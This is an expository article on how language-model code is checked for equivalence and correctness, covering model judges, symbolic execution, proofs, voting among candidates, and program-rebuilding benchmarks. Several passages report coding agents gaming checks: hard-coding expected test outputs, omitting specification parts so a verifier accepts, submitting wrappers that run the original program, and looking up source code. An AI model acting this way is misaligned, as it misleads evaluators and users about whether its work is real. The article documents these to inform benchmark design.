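Current models judge short code much more accurately than longer code. *CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of Java methods labelled by human reviewers, keeping only those whose labels agreed with the results of two sets of generated tests. GPT-5.6-Sol judged 98.8% of single pairs correctly and Kimi-K3 judged 95.3%. When methods were chained so that each passed its result to the next, accuracy on chains of ten fell to 72.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 73.3% for Kimi-K3.

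Nearly all of this decline came from equivalent pairs. Both models still flagged most of the chains that contained a difference, but they accepted only about half of the equivalent ones. Noticing a suspicious step takes less work than confirming that all ten steps match. Differential testing tends to make the opposite error, passing a faulty program because none of the inputs trigger the fault. A judge that rejects half of all correct rewrites would be of little use for approving them, but could still help choose which parts of the code to test more thoroughly.

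A correct verdict does not show that the model has found the difference. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on short Python programs with up to five small edits, where at most one edit changed the program's behaviour. Mistral-Small-24B correctly judged whether the original and edited programs were equivalent for 94.7% of the pairs, but when asked which edit had changed the behaviour, it was right only 54.4% of the time. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, was right 97.1% of the time on that question.

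Models also differ in which mistake they tend to make. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Gheyi and Assunção, 2026) tested them on contest programs that people had written in C++, Java and Python. GPT-OSS-20B correctly judged 91% to 94% of same-language pairs with one faulty program, but only 59% to 66% of those with two correct programs. Mistral-7B answered "equivalent" almost every time. Even o4-mini often changed its answer when asked the same question again with the same settings.

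### Predicting outputs without running the code

FEAgent, the tool that Kachroo and colleagues presented in October 2026, asks for predictions about particular inputs instead of a general verdict. It works as follows:

1. Ordinary code analysis turns each program into a graph of its functions, variables, branches and calls.
2. FEAgent matches the corresponding parts and lists questions to settle, such as whether both programs reject a zero denominator with the same error.
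3. A language model proposes inputs that bear on the open questions, including values on either side of each branch condition.
4. Two further model calls each receive one of the programs and predict, step by step, what it will do with the input. Neither sees the other program or the other prediction.
5. Fixed rules compare the predictions and return "equivalent", "inequivalent" or "unclear".

The separation in step 4 matters because a model given both programs may start from the conclusion that they agree and adjust its account of each to fit. The graph helps with effects far from the changed line. In the Django example, it connected the renaming function to the call that clears the cache and showed which conditions an input had to meet to reach that call.

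Kachroo and colleagues ran FEAgent, using Claude Opus 4.6, on the 1,200 Python pairs in EquiBench. FEAgent disagreed with the published label on 230 pairs, and the researchers confirmed by running the programs that 216 of these pairs behave differently on some input. A counterexample can refute only the label "equivalent", so all 216 must come from the 600 pairs with that label. They include 111 of the 200 pairs with different algorithms, 105 of the 200 with both different algorithms and renamed variables, and none of the pairs with only renamed variables.

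The refutations occur because EquiBench counted two programs as equivalent if the contest site had accepted both, which means only that both had passed the site's tests. `digits_exact` and `digits_float` come from such a pair. Still, a refuted share of more than half is surprisingly high, and it would be worth checking independently that the contest rules allow all the inputs used to refute these pairs.

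If they do, 111 of EquiBench's 400 labels for contest programs with different algorithms would be false, and a judge that was always right would have matched only 72% of them. o4-mini matched 89%, so it disagreed with 44 labels and would have accepted at least 67 of the false ones. Its high score would partly reflect the same errors as those in the contest tests.

FEAgent also examined patches for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects. A coding agent using GPT-OSS-120B had written patches that passed all the tests for 331 of the issues. The 109 predicted differences mentioned earlier were between these patches and the developers' own. Kachroo and colleagues confirmed 94 of them, or 28% of the 331. Some of these differences may be harmless, since the developers' patch may do more than the issue asked for.

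These figures measure how often FEAgent's warnings are right, but not how many differences it misses, because Kachroo and colleagues ran only the pairs and patches it had flagged. About 14% of its warnings about patches could not be confirmed. Someone who cannot run the code should expect some false alarms of this kind and cannot test the warnings to find them.

Prediction by a model is most useful when one of the programs can't be run, for instance because it needs a discontinued operating system, a licence that nobody holds any more, or equipment that would be dangerous to operate. If both programs can run, executing them takes less compute and is more reliable than predicting what they will do, and the model is mainly useful for suggesting inputs.

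### Symbolic execution

Differential testing runs each program on one input at a time. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and works out what a program would do for a group of inputs at once. At every branch, it records the condition for taking each path. A solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, can then search for an input on which two programs give different results.

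For the leap-year functions, `leap_long` has one path for years before 1582 and another for later years. A tool comparing it with `leap_short` could ask the solver for a year y on the first path such that:

- 1 ≤ y < 1582
- y is divisible by 4 and by 100
- y is not divisible by 400

The solver might return 1500 as a counterexample. On the path for years from 1582 onwards, both functions apply the same formula, so the solver would show that they give the same result for every year in that range. CrossHair applies this approach to Python functions.

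Loops require much more computation because they multiply the number of paths to check. In `top_first`, the function that finds the highest score, each score after the first either becomes the new best or does not. A list of 20 scores therefore has 2^19 (524,288) paths, and the task sets no limit on the length of the list. Tools usually examine only a fixed number of loop iterations. This is enough to distinguish `top_first` from `top_last`, which already differ on [1, 1], but it cannot rule out a difference that appears only in longer lists.

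The tool also needs an accurate description of everything the program calls, including library functions, files and network services. In the opening example, if the description of `lower()` converted one character at a time, it would omit the special rule for the Greek sigma, and the tool would wrongly declare the two counting functions equivalent.

Alive2, a widely used checker for the code that compilers work on internally, limits the number of loop iterations it checks. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alive2 accepted only 38.2% of the test programs of LLM-Vectorizer, a tool that uses a language model to rewrite code to run faster. A program that such a checker does not accept may still be correct.

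### Proofs that cover every input

A proof can handle loops of any length. These two functions add up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```python
def add_loop(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        total += i
    return total

def add_formula(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
```

The proof needs an invariant, a statement that is true after every round of the loop. Here the invariant is that `total` equals i(i + 1)/2 after round i. It holds before the loop starts, when i and `total` are both 0. If it holds after round i, the next round adds i + 1, which gives (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, so it still holds. After n rounds, `total` therefore equals the formula. The functions agree for every n from 0 upwards, but for n = −2 the loop returns 0 and the formula returns 1, so someone has to specify the valid inputs, as with testing.

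Finding invariants used to take so much expert work that engineers proved equivalence mainly for critical software such as cryptography. Language models can now do much of this work. Ye and colleagues had coding agents speed up programs in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. The agent had to prove that its version returned the same result as the original on every input, and Lean's checker had to accept the proof. The agents produced a faster version with a valid proof for 156 of 189 benchmark functions. One of these versions replaced a slow recursive search with a table of intermediate results. But half of the fastest proved versions were at most about 12% faster than the original.

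A proof of equality also removes an opportunity for cheating. An agent that knows the tests can pass them by storing the expected answers instead of doing the calculation. Ye and colleagues cite an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the GPU programs that one optimisation tool had accepted. A proof requires the program to be correct on every input, even if the agent has seen the test inputs.

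The main obstacle is that few real applications are written in Lean. Ye and colleagues therefore built a tool that translated 17 applications from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean, and the agents then produced 92 faster functions with proofs. Each proof shows that the new Lean function equals the old one, but the evidence that the Lean application behaves like the original comes from differential testing. The proofs also don't cover calls to code in other languages, or input and output such as reading files. Exact equality can be stricter than users need, for example if a rewrite changes only the last digit of a decimal.

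*Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) measured how often models can justify their verdicts. Five models were given 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two small languages invented for the study. They called 90.6% of the pairs equivalent, but a model that always gave this answer would have scored 100%. When the models had to write a proof that software could check, 56.4% of first attempts passed, rising to about 80% once the models received the checker's error messages. Claude Opus 5.5 improved from 54.5% to 97.5% with these messages, while GPT-6.1-Sol reached 94% on its first attempts.

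Opus also gave a correct verdict with a faulty argument. Two programs drew a row of a fractal, pixel by pixel, and reset their variables at different points. Opus claimed that x and y matched in both programs at the start of every pixel's loop. In one run, x was 0 there in one program and 5 in the other. The programs were still equivalent because the second one reset its variables before using them. In the checkable proof it wrote later, Opus replaced this claim with a correct invariant.

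An accepted proof in this study is weaker than one in Lean because the models could leave steps unproved if a solver confirmed them, and the solver's checks of loops were bounded. In the first proofs accepted from GPT-6-Luna and Qwen3.8-27B, these unproved steps covered about 94% of the code, compared with 16% for GPT-6.1-Sol. The acceptance rate alone does not show how much a model has proved.

Proofs still get harder quickly as programs grow. Fang and colleagues removed the proofs from verified Rust functions, linked the functions into chains and asked models to restore them. GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded on 94% of single functions, 35% of chains of three and none of the 100 chains of ten. In 19 of those 100, the verifier accepted the model's program only because the model had left out required parts of the specification, which a separate check caught every time. These proofs were about whether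 one program meets its specification, but proving that two chained programs are equivalent would likewise require connecting the parts.

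## Agreement between candidates as evidence of correctness

If a tester has many candidates for one task but no reference program, agreement among the candidates is often the best available evidence of correctness. The argument is that correct candidates all behave alike, while incorrect ones fail in different ways, so the largest group of candidates with the same behaviour is probably correct.

Suppose seven candidates must each return the median of a non-empty list. For a list of even length, the median is the mean of the two middle numbers.

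| Candidates | Method | `[9, 1, 2]` | `[1, 2, 3, 10]` |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Correct | 2 | 2.5 |
| D | Forgets to sort the list | 1 | 2.5 |
| E | Takes the upper middle number | 2 | 3 |
| F | Takes the lower middle number | 2 | 2 |
| G | Returns the mean of the whole list | 4 | 4 |

The largest cluster contains only three of the seven candidates, but it is correct. Choosing the largest cluster gives a correct program whenever the correct candidates outnumber each wrong cluster, even if they aren't a majority.

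The vote fails when many candidates make the same mistake. Suppose the task is to return the second-highest score in a list, and the description adds that tied players each take a place of their own. The answer for [90, 90, 80] is then 90. Here are two attempts:

```python
def second_distinct(scores):
    return sorted(set(scores))[-2]

def second_place(scores):
    return sorted(scores)[-2]
```

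`second_distinct` returns 80 because the set drops the repeated score. If five of seven candidates use a set despite the sentence about ties, the vote picks the wrong program. Sampling 700 candidates would not help, since about 500 of them would have the same error. If the description did not mention ties at all, both functions would be reasonable, and the vote would only identify the reading the model produces more often, which may not be the one the user meant.

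The value of agreement therefore depends on how often wrong candidates match. Let c be the chance that a candidate is correct, and a the chance that two wrong candidates behave alike on the inputs tried. If the candidates are independent samples and the inputs separate every wrong candidate from the correct ones, two candidates that agree are correct with probability

c² / (c² + (1 − c)²a).

| Chance that two wrong candidates match (a) | If half of candidates are correct | If 30% are correct |
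|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 95% |
| 20% | 83% | 48% |
| 50% | 67% | 27% |
| 100% | 50% | 16% |

When 30% of candidates are correct and two wrong candidates agree more than 43% of the time, a candidate that agrees with another is less likely to be correct than one chosen at random. Wrong candidates tend to agree more often on tasks with few possible outputs. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so the tester needs many inputs to tell wrong candidates apart.

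### From N-version programming to sampled programs

Engineers relied on agreement between programs long before language models. In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. Each version was extremely reliable, but several versions failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode used agreement to choose among programs that a model had written for contest problems. It grouped the programs by their outputs on model-written inputs and submitted one from each of the largest groups. CodeT, which Microsoft researchers published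 the same year, had the model write expected outputs as well as inputs. It grouped programs that passed the same tests and favoured groups that contained many programs and passed many tests.

### Functional clustering and the option to abstain

In Ravuri and Amarasinghe's functional clustering, a model writes both the candidates and the inputs. If the largest behaviour cluster contains at least a share τ of the candidates, the method returns a program from that cluster. Otherwise it abstains.

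For LiveCodeBench, the collection of contest problems, they sampled 50 candidates per task from GPT-4o and 50 from Claude 3 Haiku, two models from 2024. GPT-4o wrote the inputs. On the 212 tasks with a single correct output, the results were:

| Rule | Tasks answered correctly | Tasks answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Return a random candidate | 35.1% | 64.9% |
| Always return the largest cluster's program | 50.9% | 49.1% |
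| Abstain below the "2%" threshold | 36.8% | Up to 2% |
| Abstain below the "1%" threshold | 25.5% | Up to 1% |
| Abstain below the "0%" threshold | 15.6% | 0% |

The paper describes the 2% as the error rate among returned answers, but its figures only make sense as shares of all tasks. The "1%" threshold gave 54 correct answers, so even one wrong answer would have been 1.8% of those returned. At the "2%" threshold, 78 answers were correct and three or four must have been wrong, so about 4% to 5% of the returned programs were wrong. That is still much lower than the error rate from always answering.

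None of the 33 programs returned at the strictest threshold had an error. Even if these were a random sample, the true error rate could be as high as 9% at the 95% confidence level. Ravuri and Amarasinghe also chose the thresholds on the same tasks they used to measure the results, so the error rate would probably be higher on new tasks.

They derive a guarantee for the abstention rule as well. If the model produces a certain behaviour with probability C, below τ, the chance that this behaviour still reaches the threshold among n candidates is at most

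exp(−n · D), where D = τ ln(τ/C) + (1 − τ) ln((1 − τ)/(1 − C)).

For 100 candidates, τ = 0.6 and C = 0.4, the limit is about 0.0003. This limit guards against overestimating how common a behaviour is, but a common behaviour can still be wrong. If the model writes the incorrect program `second_distinct` 70% of the time, drawing more samples makes that program more likely to pass.

No wrong cluster on LiveCodeBench contained more than 57% of the candidates. This may be partly because two models each wrote half of the candidates, so a mistake that only one model made could appear in at most 50% of them. Ravuri and Amarasinghe likewise observe that the remaining errors usually occurred when one model converged on a single wrong interpretation.

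Shared misreadings of the task description limited the method more than random errors did. In 14 tasks, the winning programs had overlooked a constraint in the description. Without these tasks, the method would have answered 27% of the rest at a zero-error threshold, instead of 16%. On HumanEval, whose tasks are shorter, four wrong programs passed the 2% threshold, all because GPT-4o had misunderstood the description. After the researchers added one clarifying sentence to each description, the model produced correct programs with high agreement.

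In 38 of the 212 LiveCodeBench tasks, voting for the largest cluster selected a program that failed the benchmark's tests, although at least one other candidate passed them. The published breakdown implies that 18 of these selected programs used a valid method but were too slow.

Agreement was a more reliable sign of correctness for some models than for others, and stronger models were not always more reliable. Ravuri and Amarasinghe set each model's threshold so that it solved as many tasks as a single sample would on average. From their figures, about 10% of the programs returned for GPT-4o were wrong, compared with 13% for GPT-4.1, which solves far more tasks, and 36% for Claude 3 Haiku.

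### Choosing a program with a fuzzer

Functional clustering needs a model call for each input. DiffCodeGen, He and colleagues' tool, gets its inputs from a fuzzer instead. It samples 18 candidates, fuzzes one of them for a minute and sorts all 18 into two clusters by how often their outputs differ. It returns the medoid of the larger cluster, the candidate with the smallest total distance to the others in that cluster. If two candidates in a cluster of three always agree and the third differs from them on 10% of inputs, the medoid is one of the two.

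The 18 candidates can also come from 18 rewordings of the description or from beam search, which keeps several of the most likely partial programs at each step. Repeated sampling with the same description usually worked best.

He and colleagues compared DiffCodeGen with two methods that have a model write the test inputs. Majority voting picks the candidate that agrees most with the others on these inputs. SkyCoder compares candidates in pairs and gives both a point whenever their outputs match. The table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench tasks solved:

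| Model | Single answer | Majority voting | SkyCoder | DiffCodeGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 29.4 | 37.5 | 35.6 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 44.8 | 50.8 | 46.1 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 47.4 | 45.5 | 44.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.9 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 54.4 |

All three methods favor candidates that agree with each other, so the comparison mainly concerns how they obtain inputs and select the final candidate. GPT-5 nano, a stronger model, improved only from 88.5% to 91.2% with DiffCodeGen because it had few failures left to correct.

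Most of the gain came from the first few candidates. For GPT-4.1 nano, the share of tasks solved rose from 47.4% with one candidate to 51.9% with four, 53.8% with eight and 54.4% with 18. Splitting the 18 candidates into two clusters solved only one percentage point more than returning the medoid of all 18 (53.4%), a difference about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

DiffCodeGen's main advantage is that it uses less time and fewer tokens. With the 7B Qwen model on the researchers' own hardware, it took 47 minutes, while majority voting took 2.7 hours. With GPT-4o mini, it took 22 minutes, while SkyCoder took 9.9 hours. With the Qwen model, it used 1.1 million input tokens, compared with 6.9 million for majority voting and 27.2 million for SkyCoder. Selection needs no model calls if the candidates read standard input. If they are functions, it needs one call for all 18 candidates,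 to write the code that generates their arguments.

He and colleagues also tried replacing the vote with a judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which scored each candidate using the same inputs and outputs. This raised the share of tasks solved from 46.4% to 50.9% for candidates from the weaker GPT-4.1 nano. For candidates from GPT-4.1 mini itself and from GPT-5 nano, the judge did no better than clustering. A judge may be able to correct a wrong majority if it is stronger than the model that wrote the candidates.

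### Checking a program that already exists

Agreement can also help a tester decide whether to trust a particular program. In *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing*, Wang and Zhu (2024) had GPT-4 reword a task description five times and write a program for each version. They rejected the original program if more than half of the new ones gave a different output on at least one input. On HumanEval, this rejected 18 of 24 wrong programs and 12 of 140 correct ones. About 96% of the remaining programs were correct, up from 85%.

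The new programs in that experiment came from descriptions alone. If a model instead sees the program under test and tries to repair it, many of its versions may keep the original bug. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs*, designed TrickCatcher for this situation. It looks for bugs in programs that have passed all their existing tests:

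1. A model reads the description and the program, and writes repaired variants. TrickCatcher discards any variant that fails the existing tests.
2. The model writes an input generator, and TrickCatcher runs the program and the variants on its inputs.
3. If any variant's output differs from the program's, TrickCatcher ignores the variants that agree with the program. It takes the most common output among the others as the correct one.

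In one TrickCatcher example, a program has to decide whether three numbers are 5, 5 and 7 in some order, but it only checks that they add up to 17, so it wrongly accepts 5, 4 and 8. If four variants of the program contain this mistake and one corrects it, a majority vote would confirm the wrong answer, while TrickCatcher reports a bug.

Liu and colleagues tested TrickCatcher on two datasets of programs with known bugs. TrickyBugs contains people's contest programs, and the programs from EvalPlus came from language models. For comparison, they adapted Differential Prompting, which writes its variants from the description alone and uses majority voting. The results are for GPT-3.5 and ten variants:

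| Programs | TrickCatcher: recall | TrickCatcher: precision | Majority voting: recall | Majority voting: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrickyBugs, 251 in C++ | 29% | 70% | 16% | 61% |
| TrickyBugs, 115 in Python | 29% | 78% | 23% | 70% |
| EvalPlus, 151 in Python | 37% | 83% | 22% | 90% |

Precision is the share of reported failures that expose a real bug and give the right expected output. Recall compares the number of such failures with the number of inputs for which TrickCatcher reported no failure. Because recall counts inputs, and one good input is enough to expose a bug, a recall of 29% doesn't mean that TrickCatcher missed 71% of the bugs. With the newer DeepSeek-V3, recall on EvalPlus rose to 44% and precision to 90%.

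The two methods also differ in how they generate variants and inputs. In a separate test on the C++ programs, Liu and colleagues changed only the voting rule. With ten variants, trusting the outputs that differed raised recall from 16% to 22% and precision from 48% to 59%.

This rule works less well if the program is correct, because a single faulty variant can then raise a false alarm. On correct programs, TrickCatcher produced a wrong expected output for 2.6 of every 100 inputs with two variants and about 5 with ten. Under majority voting, the figure fell from 14 to 1.7 as the number of variants grew. Ignoring the majority therefore makes most sense when testers already have some reason to suspect a bug.

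### How often programs fail together

Even if programs share no particular mistake, they can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose programs never fail on half of the inputs, and each fails with a probability of 20% on the other half. Each program then fails on 10% of all inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 1% of inputs, but here they both fail on 2%. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* bases its analysis on this effect, which Eckhardt and Lee described in 1985.

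*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with five coding agents and 23 models instead of 27 student programmers. The task was again to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Of 69 attempts in Python, Rust and Pascal, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of these programs never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

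Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle may contain them. For example, the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 2, but the circle through all three has a radius of 2.5. If the given radius were 2.2, the faulty programs would wrongly report that the points do not fit.

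Ron and colleagues then formed every group of three programs and took a majority vote within each group. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Their published counts imply that 18 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. If so, voting eliminated nearly all the other failures, but the average number of these shared failures fell only from 157 to 131. A vote among all 48 programs would have been right every time, because the 27 that never failed were a majority.

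Failures on contest problems are also often correlated. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs by 12 models on 224 problems, keeping only programs that passed three basic tests. If failures were independent, two programs that fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests would be expected to share F₁F₂/T failures. On ordinary inputs, 66% of the pairs of faulty programs shared significantly more failures than this, and on edge cases 72% did. The calculation assumes that all tests are equally hard, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the excess.

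Voting still helped somewhat. The share of fully correct results rose from 88% for single programs to 90% for groups of three and 91% for groups of five. This was less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. The table shows how much of that possible improvement groups of three achieved:

| What varied | Same for all three programs | Different within the group |
|---|---|---|
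| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Using different models helped most, though the choice of models mattered. The failures of GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the least related, and the pair achieved 59% of the possible improvement in groups of three. But no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which was right 98% of the time. The best pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, reached 97%. Adding weaker models for variety can therefore make the result worse.

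The evidence is mixed on whether using different programming languages makes programs less likely to fail together. The missile experiment had 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The software diversity study, which covers three simple tasks and counts a pair as failing only if both programs fail, reports much larger benefits. For one task, pairing C++ with Java programs that failed on average once in 20,000 inputs reduced failures by a factor of 44,378, compared with the factor of 20,000 expected if failures were independent. According to the study, a few remaining faults can dominate results at such low failure rates, so the 224 problems are a better guide to what changing the language usually achieves.

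Nogueira and colleagues kept the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, at 0.6, while the software diversity study varied it from 0.5 to 1.5. At the highest temperature, pairing two model-written programs reduced failures by factors of 3.5 and 4.7 on two tasks, more than at lower temperatures, but the factor stayed near 1.15 on the third. Higher temperatures also produced fewer usable programs. On one task, the number that passed at least one test fell from 3,723 to 1,964. Voting needs correct candidates as well as varied mistakes, so these results do not show that a higher temperature would improve voting.

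### Telling a correct majority from a shared mistake

Two programs can fail on the same input but give different wrong answers. Nogueira and colleagues count a group of five as correct only if at least three of its programs are. Suppose the right answer is 7, and two programs return it while the other three return 4, 5 and 9. The group fails by this rule, but 7 would still win a vote by output. Their figures may therefore understate what clustering can achieve on tasks with many possible outputs, though not on yes-or-no tasks, where the two rules give the same result.

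Programs that fail in different ways can also share the same fault. Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake: they relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged in it. Differences between their wrong outputs can keep such programs from winning a vote.

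Most of the candidates can reflect the same misunderstanding of the task. One task in the software diversity study was to print the prime factors of a factorial in a prescribed layout. Of the programs by commercial models that passed at least one test, only 523 of 4,244 passed every test, compared with 2,091 of 2,840 programs by people. The study suggests that the models had trouble with the exact output format. If most of their programs used the same wrong layout, a vote would choose it.

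Matching samples from several strong models are better evidence of correctness than the same number of matching samples from one model. They are still weak evidence about a detail the description leaves out, because all the models were given the same text. Rewording the description may expose a misreading that depends on a particular phrase, but it cannot supply missing information.

The second-largest cluster can help find such gaps. If 50 candidates return 80 for [90, 90, 80] and 40 return 90, the disagreement is about how to handle ties. The tester can show the user this input and ask how ties should be handled. The user's answer then rules out every candidate that got the input wrong, however large its cluster. If nearly all candidates share the mistake, there may be no second cluster to prompt the question. The tester then needs evidence from outside the vote, such as a worked example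 in the task description or an input whose correct output somebody has calculated by hand.

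## Rebuilding whole programs and matching their behaviour

When the goal is to copy an existing program, the tester can compare each candidate with the original instead of relying on a vote among candidates. Several 2026 benchmarks use this approach to measure how well coding agents build complete software. In ProgramBench, for example, the agent can run the original program and read its documentation but cannot see its source code.

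Suppose the original is `tally`, an invented tool that counts the words in a text. According to its documentation, `--top N` prints the N most common words, but there is no mention of ties. The agent can run the original with `--top 2` on the text "b a b a c" and see what happens:

```
2 a
2 b
```

This rules out order of first appearance and suggests alphabetical order. The tester can turn the same run into a hidden test for the replacement:

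```python
def test_ties(run):
    result = run(["--top", "2"], stdin="b a b a c")
    assert result.returncode == 0
    assert result.stdout == "2 a\n2 b\n"
```

### How ProgramBench makes and filters its tests

ProgramBench, which Yang and colleagues released in May 2026, covers 200 open-source programs, from small utilities to the video converter FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. It has 248,853 tests, between 224 and 14,645 per program.

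A coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote most of the tests, and about a fifth of the final set came from the projects' own test suites. The agent could read each program's source code, documentation and existing tests. It ran the original program on many inputs and turned the results into assertions. It also measured which lines of the original had run, then wrote more tests for the lines it had missed. This loop produced a median of about 750 tests per program. Just asking for a complete test suite produced 28 on average, and six separate requests on different topics produced 52.

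Tests written this way can be too easy to pass. A linter, a tool that looks for known bad patterns in code, therefore flagged weak assertions, and the agent had to revise them. Here is how some of these patterns could let a faulty copy of `tally` through:

| What the test checks | A wrong program that passes |
|---|---|
| The exit code is 0 | One that prints nothing and exits normally |
| The output contains "a" | One that prints only its help text |
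| The output is "2 a" or "3 a" | One that sometimes miscounts |
| The output has the right format, but the test ignores any error | Any program at all |

Yang and colleagues also ran the tests on a trivially wrong dummy program. The dummy passed an average of 18.5% of a program's tests without the linter and this feedback, and 3.7% with them. They then deleted any test that the dummy still passed or that the original program failed in at least one repeat run.

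The stricter tests also lowered the scores of four leading models by 20 to 30 percentage points, without changing their ranking. The dummy's score fell by only about 15 points, so the stricter tests probably exposed faults in serious attempts as well.

Some weak tests remained in the benchmark. One of the published examples imports a small table into the database DuckDB, runs a query that should select one row, and checks that the output contains "Bob" but not "Alice". A replacement that printed Bob's row in the wrong format could pass. The linter flags any search for a string shorter than 15 characters, but a flagged test can stay in the benchmark if the original program passes it and the dummy fails it.

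The generated tests covered an average of 79.7% of lines in a sample of 100 programs, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests, many of which are unit tests not meant to exercise a whole program. Twelve projects had test suites for the complete program, and these averaged 66.1%, compared with 62.2% for the generated tests. Coverage was much lower for some large programs, such as FFmpeg (46.7%) and the documentation tool Doxygen (13%).

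A test can run a line of code without checking anything that line affects. Cheng (2026), in *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1*, gives the example of `cmatrix`, which fills the terminal with falling characters. Most of its tests concern command-line options, and the few that cover the animation check only that something happened. A replacement with a poor animation could therefore get a very high score.

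### Scores since May 2026

None of the nine models in the original study passed every test for any program. Here are the results for five of them:

| Model | Programs with all tests passed | Programs with at least 95% passed | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 3.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 2.5% | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.6% | 48.5% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0% | 0% | 38.3% |
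| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0% | 36.6% |

Opus 4.7 led by one program out of 200 on the 95% measure, while Opus 4.6 had the higher average. Each model made only one attempt per program, as Cheng points out, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Scores have risen quickly since then. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 7% (14 of the 200 programs) for that model, which ranked third among 66 models. A secondary listing for November 2026 puts the best model near 19%.

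The agents in the original study could work for six hours, but in 98% of runs they submitted their program before reaching any limit. GPT 5.4 typically stopped after 17 commands, at an average cost of 33 cents. The May scores may therefore reflect when the agents stopped as much as what they could build. Within the study, runs that cost more scored only slightly better, but even Opus 4.7 cost less than four dollars per program on average.

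### MirrorCode

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with the AI evaluator METR, gives agents far more time and money. One attempt ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. The benchmark has 25 programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for compression and cryptography. The agent must write each replacement in a given language, which on the current leaderboard is usually Go or Ada. Ada has much less published code to learn from.

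The comparison is stricter than in ProgramBench. Standard output and standard error must match the original's exactly, so an Ada program must reproduce the wording of a Go program's error messages. Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests, and the agent must pass all of them to solve the task.

The agent can see most of the tests and check its score on them as it works. Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of the tests, so an agent that only stored the expected outputs of the visible tests would fail the hidden ones.

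In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt `gotree`, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of Go, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a command for editing date annotations. Epoch AI considers them near-perfect, although they did not solve the task under the benchmark's rule.

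When the benchmark launched in June 2026, Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 56%, but every model failed on the most complex programs (The Decoder, *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*). The benchmark's developers, quoted in *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026), say the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. The current leaderboard leaves out the smallest programs and allows larger budgets, so its scores are not comparable with those from the launch.

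The same model scored 56% on MirrorCode and 0% on ProgramBench within two months. Larger budgets and visible tests probably explain part of the gap. The choice of programs also matters, because MirrorCode's developers selected programs they thought an engineer could rebuild from the information given.

Memorisation may have raised some scores on both benchmarks, because the original programs are open-source and the models probably saw some of their code in training. Epoch AI screened for this and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on others they seemed to remember. Memorisation therefore does not explain most of the results.

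### Wrapping the original

An agent can match a program's behaviour perfectly by submitting a replacement that runs the original. If the replacement for `tally` is a one-line script that passes its arguments to the original, every outcome record will match, so comparing outputs cannot detect this.

In an early trial of RepoMod-Bench, in which agents translate projects into other programming languages, OpenAI's Codex CLI passed 99.5% of the tests, but only three of its ten programs were real translations. Five were wrappers around the original program, and two relied on outside libraries or existing code. Li and colleagues had not yet forbidden such shortcuts.

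Yang and colleagues had similar trouble when they gave agents access to the internet. A panel of nine language-model judges flagged 20% to 36% of the attempts by three stronger models, mostly for looking up the source code. The judges often disagreed, for example about whether an agent may read the code of a library that the original uses. The researchers blocked internet access instead. They also made the original unreadable and deleted every copy of it before scoring. MirrorCode runs the replacement in a separate sandbox that does not contain the original.

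### Testing what the agent could not know about

Critics of ProgramBench argue that some of its tasks are unfair. Their best-known example is `seqtk`, a tool for genetic sequences. They say the hidden tests for this task use two commands that the documentation given to the agent does not mention. One is `kfreq`, which counts short stretches of a sequence.

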